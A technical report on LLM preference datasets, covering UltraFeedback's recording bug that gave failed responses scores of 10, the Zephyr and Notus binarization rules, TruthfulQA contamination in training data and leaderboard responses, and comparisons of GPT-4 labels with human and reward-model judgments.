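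Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods find the true reward function given enough data. With large amounts of data, the full-ranking method has lower variance, so it needs fewer rankings for the same precision. For limited data, their guarantee for the full-ranking method is weaker because it includes a factor that grows with K, but they attribute this to a loose proof. The proofs assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, and the efficiency result also assumes that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model.

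Zhu and Jiao, who also worked on Nectar, used the full-ranking method for Starling's reward models. GPT-4's rankings may not meet the assumption of the Plackett-Luce model that a judge's choices depend only on the quality of the responses and on chance. The model doesn't account for position bias, and it can't correct a preference that GPT-4 applies throughout the corpus. Zhu, Frick and colleagues warn in the model card for Starling-RM-7B-alpha, the first of these reward models, that it probably shares GPT-4's preference for longer responses and certain formats.

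### Argilla's corpora

Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, built its preference corpora with distilabel, its open-source software for generating and labeling data with language models. It made one corpus by turning Capybara, a set of multi-turn conversations, into preference pairs. It made another by repairing an existing corpus, and documented the repair step by step.

Argilla started with Intel's Orca pairs, a set of 12,859 prompts with two responses each. The set's makers had assumed that the response from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo was always better, without having a judge compare the two. Argilla's *Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo* explains how the company tested this assumption. Argilla shuffled the responses in each pair, had GPT-4 Turbo rate both and give its reasons, and compared the ratings with the original labels.

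In about 2,000 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the response labeled "rejected", so Argilla swapped the labels. About 4,000 other pairs, nearly a third of the corpus, were ties. A strict ranking would have given each of these a winner. Argilla's code also counts a pair as a tie if GPT-4 Turbo returned no usable rating.

Argilla's recommended version leaves out the ties, as well as pairs whose chosen response scored below 8. The score cutoff addresses a weakness of UltraFeedback, where the chosen response may be only the best of four poor ones. A third filter removes prompts that closely match training questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. These filters leave 5,922 of the original 12,859 pairs. Argilla reports that a model trained on the filtered set did better than the same model trained on the full set, but the tutorial gives no scores.

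GPT-4 Turbo saw each pair in only one order. Position bias therefore can't have consistently favored either of Intel's labels, but it may have caused some of the swaps. Argilla kept the original labels, the ratings and the written reasons in the released file, so other developers can undo the swaps or choose a different cutoff.

### License terms

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. This restriction affects any corpus labeled by GPT-4, even if the responses written by OpenAI's models are removed, because the labels are also output.

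The Starling releases pass on the restriction against competing with OpenAI, but their wording is somewhat inconsistent. The cards for the 7B reward model and the chat model name the Apache 2.0 license, which normally allows commercial use, on condition that nobody uses the model to compete with OpenAI. The card for *Starling-RM-34B*, a later reward model by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, applies the condition to the dataset instead. All three cards also describe the dataset and model as a research preview for non-commercial use only. They add conditions from other sources, including ShareGPT's privacy practices and the base model's license.

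OpenAI's terms were a minor obstacle for a university group but a legal risk for a company that wanted to sell a chatbot. It was less clear whether the terms could bind someone who had only downloaded a public dataset and never agreed to them. Commercial developers therefore had a reason to pay for human labels or use a judge with a more permissive license, even though GPT-4's labels were cheap.

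## The scoring error in UltraFeedback and how ratings became pairs

To train with DPO on UltraFeedback, a developer has to use the scores of four responses to select one as chosen and another as rejected, a step called binarization. In late 2023, this step carried a fault in UltraFeedback's overall scores into the training data of Zephyr, a chat model with seven billion parameters from Hugging Face's H4 team.

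### Zephyr's rule

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) took the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring response would have made the labels more reliable by making the score gap as wide as possible, but they wanted more variety and a harder task for DPO. A model that can already tell a good answer from gibberish learns little from a pair that only shows that difference. However, the random draw sometimes picks the runner-up, which may be almost as good as the chosen response.

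It matters which score the rule uses, because the error was in the overall scores and Zephyr would have avoided it by using the average of the aspect ratings. Tunstall and colleagues write of the "highest mean score", which sounds like that average. But Argilla inspected the pairs used for Zephyr and reports that they came from the overall scores. The phrase in the Zephyr paper was probably loose wording.

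### Scores of 10 for useless responses

Argilla found the error while developing distilabel. Its staff loaded UltraFeedback into the company's annotation tool and sorted the examples by the score of the chosen response, highest first. Many of the top responses were bad, and when the staff displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the scores, they found scathing critiques of responses that had scored a perfect 10.

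In one case, the prompt told the model to act as a customer service chatbot for the bank Wells Fargo and to ask for the customer's details in a structured format. According to GPT-4's critique, the model produced no output, but the recorded score was 10.

*Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a GitHub task description dated November 27, 2023, explains that responses with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high score of 10, or perhaps 8.0 or 7.5. If so, GPT-4 had judged these responses correctly, and the mistake happened afterwards, when software recorded the scores. The software may have treated any value up to 1 as a fraction of full marks and multiplied it by ten, turning 1 into 10 and 0.75 into 7.5. This is only a guess from the pattern, but it would explain why the worst responses got the best scores while a 2 or a 3 stayed as it was.

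Argilla reported the bug to OpenBMB, the open-source group that publishes UltraFeedback, and alerted the H4 team.

Repairing the scores was harder than spotting the fault, because a false 10 looks the same as a real one. The critique distinguishes them, so dvsrepo proposed running sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, on the critique of each prompt's top-scoring response. Where a high score came with a negative critique, the simplest correction was to divide the score by ten.

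A collaborator on the project tried this two days later with a small language model as the classifier. About 1,800 responses had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique, and most of them needed correcting. Responses that scored at least 8 but below 10 looked mostly acceptable, even those with the most negative critiques, so the error seems to have been largely confined to the 10s. The collaborator also measured the correlation between scores and critique sentiment. It was 0.35 across nearly all prompts, so higher scores tended to come with more positive critiques. Among the 9,964 prompts with top scores of about 9 or more, it was −0.60, so a higher score in that group was a sign of a worse response.

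Argilla later estimated that about 2,000 examples were faulty. The number is uncertain because the classifier also made mistakes. It rated the Wells Fargo critique 99% positive, perhaps because GPT-4, which was instructed to give constructive feedback, had ended with some encouraging advice. A filter for negative critiques would have missed that case.

### One prompt, three different winners

An invented example shows how the error affects a training pair. A user asks for a two-sentence explanation of why leaves change color in autumn. Response A ignores the question and asks whether it can help with anything else. Response B is accurate and well written but four sentences long. Response C is accurate and has two sentences. Response D gets part of the chemistry wrong.

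| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean of aspects | GPT-4's overall score | Recorded overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 5 | 5 |

With the recorded overall scores, A is the chosen response. The other three are all better than A, so the pair is backwards whichever one the random draw selects as the rejected response.

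Once A's score is restored to 1, B has the highest overall score, but C has the highest mean aspect rating. Either choice is defensible. GPT-4 critiqued B without access to the other responses and may have scored it highly for its extra detail. It rated the aspects with access to all four responses, and comparison with C makes it clear that B ignored the two-sentence limit.

Both sound rules rank A and D below B and C. They conflict only when the draw pairs B with C, which happens a third of the time under each rule. The overall score then makes B chosen and C rejected, and the aspect mean does the reverse.

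### How much harm 2,000 errors can do

The 2,000 faulty scores affect 0.8% of UltraFeedback's 255,864 responses. But Zephyr's rule chooses the highest-scoring response for each prompt, so nearly every false 10 becomes a chosen response. With one pair for each of about 64,000 prompts, the errors corrupt about 3% of the pairs, four times their share of the responses. Recording real 10s as 1s would have done less damage. The second-best response would have replaced the best one, and in most pairs the chosen response would still have been better than the rejected one.

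DPO then gives the reversed pairs extra influence, because it weights a pair more heavily when the model's implicit rewards contradict the label. Suppose that partway through training, the implicit reward of a good response is two points above that of a bad one. DPO gives the pair a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12, if the label is correct, and σ(2), or 0.88, if it is reversed, which is about seven times as much. The weight on reversed pairs grows as the model gets better at telling good responses from bad ones, so these pairs increasingly train it against what it has learned.

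Despite the errors, Zephyr did well on the chat benchmarks of its day. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give a bigger reason to doubt the labels. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, they found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70 to 80% of the chosen labels in UltraFeedback and three similar corpora. Most of that disagreement concerns pairs with no known recording error.

### Argilla's new pairs and Notus

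Before the overall scores were corrected, Argilla made new pairs from the mean of the four aspect ratings and released them as ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences. It then used the pairs to train a model called Notus, following Zephyr's recipe and starting from a version of Mistral 7B that H4 had already fine-tuned on conversations. According to Argilla, Notus and Zephyr differ only in their preference data.

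The new pairs had a different chosen response for about half of the prompts, or about 32,000. At least 15 out of every 16 of these changes must have come from the switch to aspect ratings. The 2,000 false 10s could have caused at most 2,000 changes, because a faulty score can change the chosen response only for its own prompt.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on the estimate of 2,000. Even if all 9,964 prompts with very high top scores had been faulty, they would make up less than a third of the changes. A large number of false 7.5s and 8.0s could change the conclusion, but the check of critiques found little sign of them among scores of 8 and above.

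The figure is better evidence of how loosely GPT-4's two verdicts agree. Two unrelated rules would pick the same response out of four 25% of the time, and these two did so about 50% of the time. Some of the changes must be trivial, because two responses often have equal or nearly equal scores, so a small difference decides which comes first. But some would be like B and C in the example, where GPT-4 rated one response higher when it judged each separately and the other higher when it rated them together.

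So a comparison of Notus with Zephyr mainly tests the new rule, with the removal of the errors as a smaller part of the change. Argilla published these results:

| Benchmark | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, average | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| ARC (science questions) | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 84.36 | 84.78 |
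| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 77.74 | 79.40 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 9.66 | 8.91 |

Argilla highlighted the AlpacaEval result, on which Notus beat both Zephyr and Anthropic's Claude 2. Its lead over Zephyr is 0.82 points, or about seven of the 805 instructions, which is smaller than the standard error of 1.03 that Tunstall and colleagues give for Zephyr's score alone. Its lead over Claude 2, which scored 91.36%, is less than one instruction. Notus scored very slightly below Zephyr on MT-Bench, so the two models are about level on the two benchmarks that use GPT-4 as a judge.

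The leaderboard favors Notus a little more. Notus leads on five of the seven tests, by roughly two points or more on four of them. The tests have fixed answers, so GPT-4's preferences play no part in the scoring. Notus's one clear loss is on TruthfulQA, but neither score there is reliable because both models had trained on the benchmark's questions. Without TruthfulQA, Notus's lead in the average grows from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

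dvsrepo concluded that avoiding the overall score had produced a better model. That is more than the results can support. They come from one training run of Notus and one of Zephyr, carried out by different teams on different machines, and two runs on identical data can also come out slightly apart. The results do make it unlikely that the new pairs were worse. They also show how little a chat benchmark may register when half of the chosen responses change.

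### Which score trains better

Argilla's new rule avoided the faulty numbers, but the overall score might still be the better choice once corrected. Argilla called this "a very interesting open question" and planned to test it. The H4 team had done one early check of the aspect rule. In an edit to the Notus model card, dvilasuero thanks them for running an extra experiment to validate it, but gives no result.

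The overall score benefits from the critique's reasoning, while the aspect ratings benefit from direct comparison and a defined scale. Averaging the four aspect ratings should also cancel some of GPT-4's random variation, though less than if the ratings were independent, because a high rating on one aspect probably raises the others somewhat.

Cui and colleagues trained one version of their reward model, UltraRM, on the aspect means and another on the overall scores, mixing the same human-labeled data into both. They then measured how often each version agreed with human choices. On three of the four test sets, the versions were within one percentage point of each other. On the fourth, WebGPT, the aspect version reached 65.2% and the overall version 62.0%.

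WebGPT is the most informative of the four sets because neither version had trained on it. The training mix included data from the same sources as the other three, so both versions could learn those human preferences directly, whatever UltraFeedback contributed. A third version, trained only on UltraFeedback's aspect ratings, scored 65.1% on WebGPT, which suggests that UltraFeedback was responsible for nearly all of the performance on this set. A difference between UltraFeedback's two kinds of scores should also be most visible there.

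Cui and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because scoring each aspect separately is more precise and because rating four responses together keeps GPT-4's scoring consistent. The false 10s may also explain it. It is unclear whether the overall version was trained before or after the repair, so the 62.0% may not reflect what correct overall scores would achieve.

A rough calculation suggests that the errors would explain only part of the gap. Each faulty response appears in three of its prompt's six pairs, so 2,000 of them would affect about 6,000 pairs. That is under 2% of the pairs from UltraFeedback and under 1% of the 749,702 pairs in the whole mix. But UltraRM's loss has a margin that grows with the difference between the two scores. A false 10 is usually far above the other scores for the same prompt, so the loss would have pushed for an especially large reward difference in the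 pairs that were backwards.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the closest thing to a direct test on chat models. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-following model from the Allen Institute for AI, with DPO on 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs. One run used pairs based on the overall score, and the other used the aspect mean.

| Category | Starting model | Overall score | Aspect mean |
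|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction-following | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

Using the overall score raised the model's average by 3.5 points, and using the aspect mean raised it by 4.2, so most of the benefit of training on UltraFeedback did not depend on which score was used. The aspect mean did about two points better in reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following, and slightly worse in the other three categories. The gain in reasoning is useful evidence because a program can check the answers to those tests.

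This comparison has the same weakness as UltraRM's. Ivison and colleagues used a version of the corpus released by Argilla, which they describe as manually cleaned, but it's unclear from that description whether the overall scores were cleaned too. If the false 10s were still there, around 3% of the pairs in the overall run were backwards, and some of the 0.7-point difference comes from the error.

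The aspect mean is still probably the better choice. It did better in both comparisons and doesn't depend on finding every false 10. The advantage is modest, though, and its size with fully corrected scores is uncertain. Measuring it would take two training runs on the same corrected file, differing only in the score used.

Averaging also gives all four aspects equal weight, a drawback that no repair can remove. A fluent, confident and thorough response that is false could get ratings of 5, 1, 5 and 5, for a mean of 4.0, and beat a sound but plainer response with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 3, for a mean of 3.75. A developer who cares most about truthfulness could give that rating more weight, but only by going back to the original ratings, because the finished pairs don't contain them.

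Safety can't be recovered in this way because GPT-4 never rated it. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 pairs from a widely used binarized version of UltraFeedback with other models to test what the dataset favors. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained to judge safety agreed on 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

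## TruthfulQA questions in the training data, and the cleaned releases

TruthfulQA is a test set with no training split, but it was one of the six sources of UltraFeedback's prompts. A model trained on UltraFeedback had therefore been trained on questions that the Open LLM Leaderboard later used to test it. Nectar also contains TruthfulQA questions.

### How the questions got in

Cui and colleagues deliberately included the TruthfulQA questions because they wanted prompts likely to elicit falsehoods from a model. TruthfulQA also comes with reference answers, which make it easier for GPT-4 to judge whether a response's confidence matches its accuracy. They took only the training set from FalseQA, so its test set could still be used for evaluation, but TruthfulQA has no separate training set.

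TruthfulQA's reference answers make the leak worse than the questions alone would. UltraFeedback's responses come from its 17 models, so the preference pairs don't necessarily contain those answers. But if GPT-4 was given the reference answers when it rated the responses, the chosen response will tend to agree with them, and training on the pairs rewards that agreement.

Cui and colleagues checked for contamination only against the three tests in their own chat evaluation. They searched for 13-word sequences that UltraFeedback shared with AlpacaEval and the test sets of Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and removed the 48 matching samples. There were too many other benchmarks to check thoroughly, so they advised researchers to compare UltraFeedback with their own benchmarks before using it.

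The same search would have missed many TruthfulQA questions anyway, because they are too short. "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", for example, has nine words. The paper's PPO model, trained on UltraFeedback's prompts, beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in the TruthfulQA category of the Evol-Instruct test set. If that category reuses TruthfulQA's questions, the search could have left them in the training data, which may have affected this result.

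### What the leaderboard did

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told the leaderboard's staff about the problem in late 2023, posting as natolambert in a discussion titled *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. He named Zephyr and a model the institute was still building, and warned that the questions probably gave such models an unrealistic boost. The staff asked him for a list of affected models, then closed the discussion for inactivity.

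The institute was stricter with its own results. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the Tülu 2 paper, omits TruthfulQA from every comparison that includes a model trained on UltraFeedback. Argilla learned of the problem only after it had trained Notus. In an edit to the Notus model card, alvarobartt wrote that the TruthfulQA result was probably inaccurate and that Argilla would remove the questions from future releases.

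The leaderboard's maintainers acted after a second discussion, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, in which a participant listed ten suspect entries from the top 20. There was good reason to clear two of them, because Upstage had trained SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback and another developer had built the second model on SOLAR.

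The other eight entries apparently all descend from one model, LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, which its developer had trained on Nectar. Their number grew through merging, which combines the weights of existing models into a new one and needs very little computation. Trinity-v1 was a merge that included LeoScorpius. Its successor, go-bruins-v2.1.1, was based on trinity-v1, and GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B in turn included go-bruins. People tended to merge the models that scored highest, so a model with an inflated score was likely to be used in the next merge.

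The staff tested the suspected models with an unfinished detection tool and found them contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. They flagged them and decided to hide flagged models by default. Testing the whole leaderboard would have taken a lot of computing power, because the tool uses the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text, and the leaderboard hadn't saved these. The staff therefore relied on users to report further cases. An edit by Nathan Habib to the leaderboard's code shows several more merged models flagged with a link to the same discussion.

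A flag meant that a model's score was unreliable, but some users still thought highly of the flagged models. One called go-bruins the best he had tried for fantasy games. Another objected that hiding models would also hide careful work such as Starling. The math benchmark GSM8K was also a concern. A detection tool that one participant ran on trinity-v1 returned 0.95 for GSM8K, and another participant had suggested manually checking any model that scored above 0.9. Nectar's TruthfulQA questions therefore may not fully explain these models' high rankings.

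### How the questions reached Nectar

The evidence for contamination in Nectar is that some samples list TruthfulQA in the field that records their source. These samples most likely came through UltraFeedback, since Nectar's builders took prompts from it and TruthfulQA is not among their other five known sources. A user could also have pasted a TruthfulQA question into a conversation that ended up in ShareGPT or LMSYS-Chat-1M, but such a sample would probably be labeled with the name of the chat collection.

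### The cleaned releases

The Allen Institute and Argilla each published a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, but the two versions use different GPT-4 scores. The Allen Institute started from the H4 team's pairs, which use the overall score, while Argilla started from its own pairs, which use the mean aspect rating.

Argilla's catalog, *preference datasets for dpo*, lists another version that keeps every rejected response instead of picking one at random, so a prompt can produce up to three pairs.

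| Version | Publisher | Contents | TruthfulQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | OpenBMB | 63,967 prompts with four rated responses each | Included |
| ultrafeedback_binarized | Hugging Face H4 | Pairs based on the overall score, about 61,100 for training and 2,000 for testing | Included in Zephyr's training data, perhaps removed later |
| ultrafeedback_binarized_cleaned | Allen Institute | H4's pairs after filtering | Removed |
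| ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences | Argilla | About 63,600 pairs based on the mean aspect rating | Included |
| ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences-cleaned | Argilla | About 60,900 pairs based on the mean aspect rating | Removed |
| Version with all rejected responses | Argilla | Up to three pairs per prompt | Removed |

Argilla's cleaned file is missing more than the TruthfulQA prompts. Ivison and colleagues used it in their 2024 study of DPO and PPO and trained on 60,908 pairs, about 2,700 fewer than in Argilla's first version. They count only 811 TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback, which leaves about 1,900 missing pairs unexplained. Some of those pairs may have contained test questions under another source label, and others may have had different faults. Ivison and colleagues also removed any malformed examples they found.

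The table's counts for H4's file, taken from *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), add up to about 63,100 pairs, between 820 and 920 fewer than the number of prompts in UltraFeedback. This difference is close to the number of TruthfulQA questions, so H4 may have removed them after it trained Zephyr. The count alone can't confirm this, because H4 could have dropped other prompts.

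The similar names made it hard for users to tell which models were affected. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo asked the developers of StableLM Zephyr 3B, a small chat model trained on H4's version, whether they had filtered out the questions and whether they planned to retrain on a clean file.

In the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress*, Lambert suggested that using GPT-4-judged benchmarks to test a model trained on UltraFeedback could also count as contamination, of a kind that is hard to measure. Removing prompts doesn't solve this problem, and a search for matching text won't detect it.

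### How much the questions raised scores

Zephyr scored 57.45 on TruthfulQA and Notus scored 54.37, but both were trained on questions from the benchmark, so their scores can't show how much the contamination helped. Measuring the effect would require a third model trained the same way without those questions.

Any boost on TruthfulQA had a reduced effect on the leaderboard's ranking, because the average covered seven tests when Argilla published its results. Seven extra points on TruthfulQA would raise the average by one point, which was still more than Notus's lead over Zephyr.

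The best evidence on the size of the boost comes from Ivison and colleagues, who split UltraFeedback by prompt source and trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on each part separately. They also trained it on the cleaned corpus and on other preference data. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions that each model answered both truthfully and informatively.

| Preference data | Pairs | TruthfulQA score |
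|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback, TruthfulQA prompts only | 811 | 55.7 |
| UltraFeedback, FalseQA prompts only | 2,339 | 60.8 |
| UltraFeedback, FLAN prompts only | 20,939 | 62.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Argilla's cleaned version | 60,908 | 69.3 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 |
| Anthropic's human comparisons | 158,530 | 65.6 |
| StackExchange votes | 500,000 | 67.4 |

Training on TruthfulQA's prompts lowered the score by about a point, while training on the cleaned corpus raised it by 12.7 points. A model can therefore improve substantially on this benchmark without training on its questions. Training on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which has no obvious connection to TruthfulQA, raised the score by 10.8 points.

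The contamination was not necessarily harmless, because the model may not have trained long enough on only 811 pairs to change much. The amount of training can matter a lot. When Ivison and colleagues cut the StackExchange data to 60,908 pairs, the model scored 56.2, slightly below where it started. But a small set can also have an effect, since 2,339 FalseQA pairs were enough for a gain of 4.2 points.

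The test format is another reason for caution. Ivison and colleagues had the models write answers and used trained classifiers to judge them. The leaderboard used a multiple-choice version that measures how much probability a model assigns to listed true and false answers. DPO shifts the probabilities of responses, so training on the questions might help more with the multiple-choice version than with written answers.

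The contamination therefore probably caused only a small part of the improvement in written answers, but its effect on Zephyr's and Notus's leaderboard scores is unknown. Researchers could measure that effect directly, with little compute, by training the same model on the same pairs with and without the 811 prompts, then scoring both models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

### Later studies and newer benchmarks

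The cleaned releases did not fully replace the earlier ones. Ivison and colleagues used Argilla's cleaned version in 2024, but *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used H4's in 2026. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) used all 63,967 original prompts, whose listed sources include TruthfulQA. For its on-policy data, the study sampled two new responses to each prompt and had a smaller model, PairRM, choose between them. This doesn't remove the contamination, because the test questions are still among the prompts. A TruthfulQA score from such a study should be read with the same caution as Zephyr's.

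Newer preference data overlaps much less with TruthfulQA. *SmolTulu* (2024) checked the preference mixture for Tülu 3, a later model family from the Allen Institute, and reported 0.61% contamination with TruthfulQA. If that is a share of the benchmark's questions, it is about five of the 817, while UltraFeedback contains nearly all of them. The rate was 1.24% for AlpacaEval and 0.36% for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. It was zero for GSM8K, the instruction-following test IFEval, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures describe the whole mixture, so they don't show how much UltraFeedback itself overlaps with the newer tests.

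Contamination also affects the testing of reward models. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared several preference datasets with RewardBench, using a script from the benchmark's maintainers that looks for shared sequences of seven or more words. They found matches for 381 of RewardBench's prompts in Nectar, and for 800 in a mixture of about 700,000 pairs that Dong and colleagues had assembled from UltraFeedback and seven other datasets. One reason for the overlap is that RewardBench borrows prompts from older tests, some of which took them from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

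The matches don't necessarily mean the scores are inflated. A seven-word sequence can be a common phrase, and a shared prompt doesn't reveal which of the benchmark's two responses is better. Liu and colleagues also removed most of the matching pairs from their own dataset, cutting it from about 80,000 pairs to 77,000, and retrained their two reward models. The smaller model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. If the overlap had been raising the scores, removing most of it should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's standard for a better response, but they did not examine the pairs closely enough to be sure.

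## Checks of the labels by people and by other models

The cleaned releases removed test questions and avoided the false 10s, but kept GPT-4's judgments. Researchers have checked those judgments against the choices of people and other models.

### Three students and 400 pairs

Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses and mark each as a win, a tie or a loss. They drew 100 pairs from UltraFeedback and 100 from each of three test sets: AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which two judges gave the same verdict, which would be 33% if they were guessing.

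| Judge | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Majority of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| Student 1 | – | 58.1 | 54.7 | 60.3 |
| Student 2 | 58.1 | – | 55.4 | 63.3 |
| Student 3 | 54.7 | 55.4 | – | 62.0 |

GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, and two students agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. With 400 pairs, that difference is too small to show that GPT-4 is the better judge, but it seems to agree with a student about as often as another student does.

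Cui and colleagues emphasize GPT-4's 68.6% agreement with the majority vote, which they take as a sign that GPT-4 reflects people's collective preference better than any one person's. Some of the rise over its agreement with individual students may come from leaving out hard cases. When three students give three different verdicts, there is no majority, and Cui and colleagues dropped such pairs in a follow-up analysis of only the test sets, leaving 266 of the 300 pairs. If they did the same for the 68.6% figure, and the UltraFeedback pairs had as many splits, dropping those pairs would by itself raise GPT-4's agreement with individual students to about 63%.

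Only a quarter of the sample comes from the corpus itself, and Cui and colleagues give no separate result for it. If GPT-4 had agreed with the students on just 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs and an average of 63% on the test sets, the overall figure would still be the reported 59.7%. A separate figure would also be rough, because the margin of error for 100 pairs is about ten percentage points either way. GPT-4 also did a different job on the test sets, comparing two responses directly instead of rating four responses on four aspects. The study is decent evidence that GPT-4 can judge chat responses, but weak evidence about the labels in UltraFeedback.

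The follow-up analysis shows where GPT-4 and people part ways. It compares how often each judge preferred the responses of the paper's own models.

| Judge | AlpacaEval wins (%) | Evol-Instruct wins (%) | UltraChat wins (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1 | 59.6 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| Majority of students | 78.5 | 68.1 | 46.3 | 64.3 |

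Cui and colleagues call the human results mostly consistent with GPT-4's. The averages are only three points apart because larger differences on two prompt collections largely cancel out. GPT-4 was 11 points less favorable than the students on Evol-Instruct and nearly 15 points more favorable on UltraChat. UltraFeedback takes 10,000 prompts from each of these collections, so GPT-4's labels may differ from people's choices in different ways across the corpus. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from another company, was further from the students on average than GPT-4 was.

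On coding, math and logic questions, GPT-4 gave fewer ties and more losses than the students did. Cui and colleagues had an expert work out the correct answers, which gave 42.1% wins, 26.3% ties and 31.6% losses, close to the students' verdicts. So GPT-4 was probably the one in error. The sample may have been as small as 19 questions, the lowest number that fits those percentages.

### What it means when a reward model disagrees

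Reward models can check a whole corpus, which would be very expensive to do with people. Djuhera and colleagues scored both responses in every pair of five datasets with FsfairX, an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained by Dong and colleagues. The scores agreed with the labels on 70 to 80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and three of the other datasets.

One of those three is HelpSteer2, whose ratings come from people. GPT-4's labels therefore did about as well as human ones, and the shortfall isn't unique to AI labeling. The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, did better. Its maker created the rejected responses by adding bugs to working code, so it is less disputable which response is worse.

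Some disagreement with the labels can occur without anyone making a mistake. Djuhera and colleagues note that UltraFeedback sometimes gives the chosen and rejected responses the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. If a tenth of the pairs were tied, even a perfect scorer would agree with only about 95% of the labels.

For the rest, the scorer may be wrong instead of the label. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that the labels are right with probability a and the scorer with probability b, and that their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

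agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

For an agreement of 75%, the accuracy of the labels depends heavily on that of the scorer:

| Accuracy of the scorer | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|
| 75% | 100% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 85% | 86% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 78% |

The labels could therefore be nearly perfect, or more than a fifth of them could be wrong. If the scorer and GPT-4 make some of the same errors, such as overrating long answers, the labels are worse than they appear in the table.

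FsfairX's disagreement with a label is, on its own, a poor reason to call the label wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this scorer got 84.7% on RewardBench but only 63.1% on a set of 16,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. No model could get close to 100% on the Arena set because people's votes are noisy, but FsfairX still agrees with these votes less often than with GPT-4's labels.

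Djuhera and colleagues trained slightly better models after dropping disputed pairs from a newer human-labeled dataset, which suggests that some disputed labels harm training. But their result doesn't give an error rate for UltraFeedback.

### Which scorers were independent

Djuhera and colleagues describe FsfairX as independent, although their appendix lists UltraFeedback among FsfairX's training data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback supplies 340,025 of the about 796,000 pairs in the training mix, or 43%, more than twice as many as any other source.

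The agreement is less impressive because FsfairX had learned from GPT-4's ratings of the same responses. The disagreement is harder to interpret. Many labels may have been too inconsistent for the model to learn, or the other 57% of the mix may have taught it different preferences. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between GPT-4's aspect ratings and its overall scores. Averaging the aspect ratings produces exactly 340,025 pairs, so FsfairX probably learned from those averages. Hugging Face's widely used version of the corpus relies on the overall scores, which often pick a different response. If Djuhera and colleagues scored that version, this difference explains some of the mismatches.

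They checked their results with a second reward model, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, but only for two of the other datasets. The score differences had a broadly similar distribution, with more extreme values in both directions. The check is partly relevant to UltraFeedback because one of the two, TuluDPO, includes some UltraFeedback data.

*Helpful or Safe?*, the 2026 study, rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three scorers, which it also calls independent. Two of them come from the same model, ArmoRM, which rates several qualities separately and combines the ratings into a general score. The study used the general score as one scorer and a single safety rating as another.

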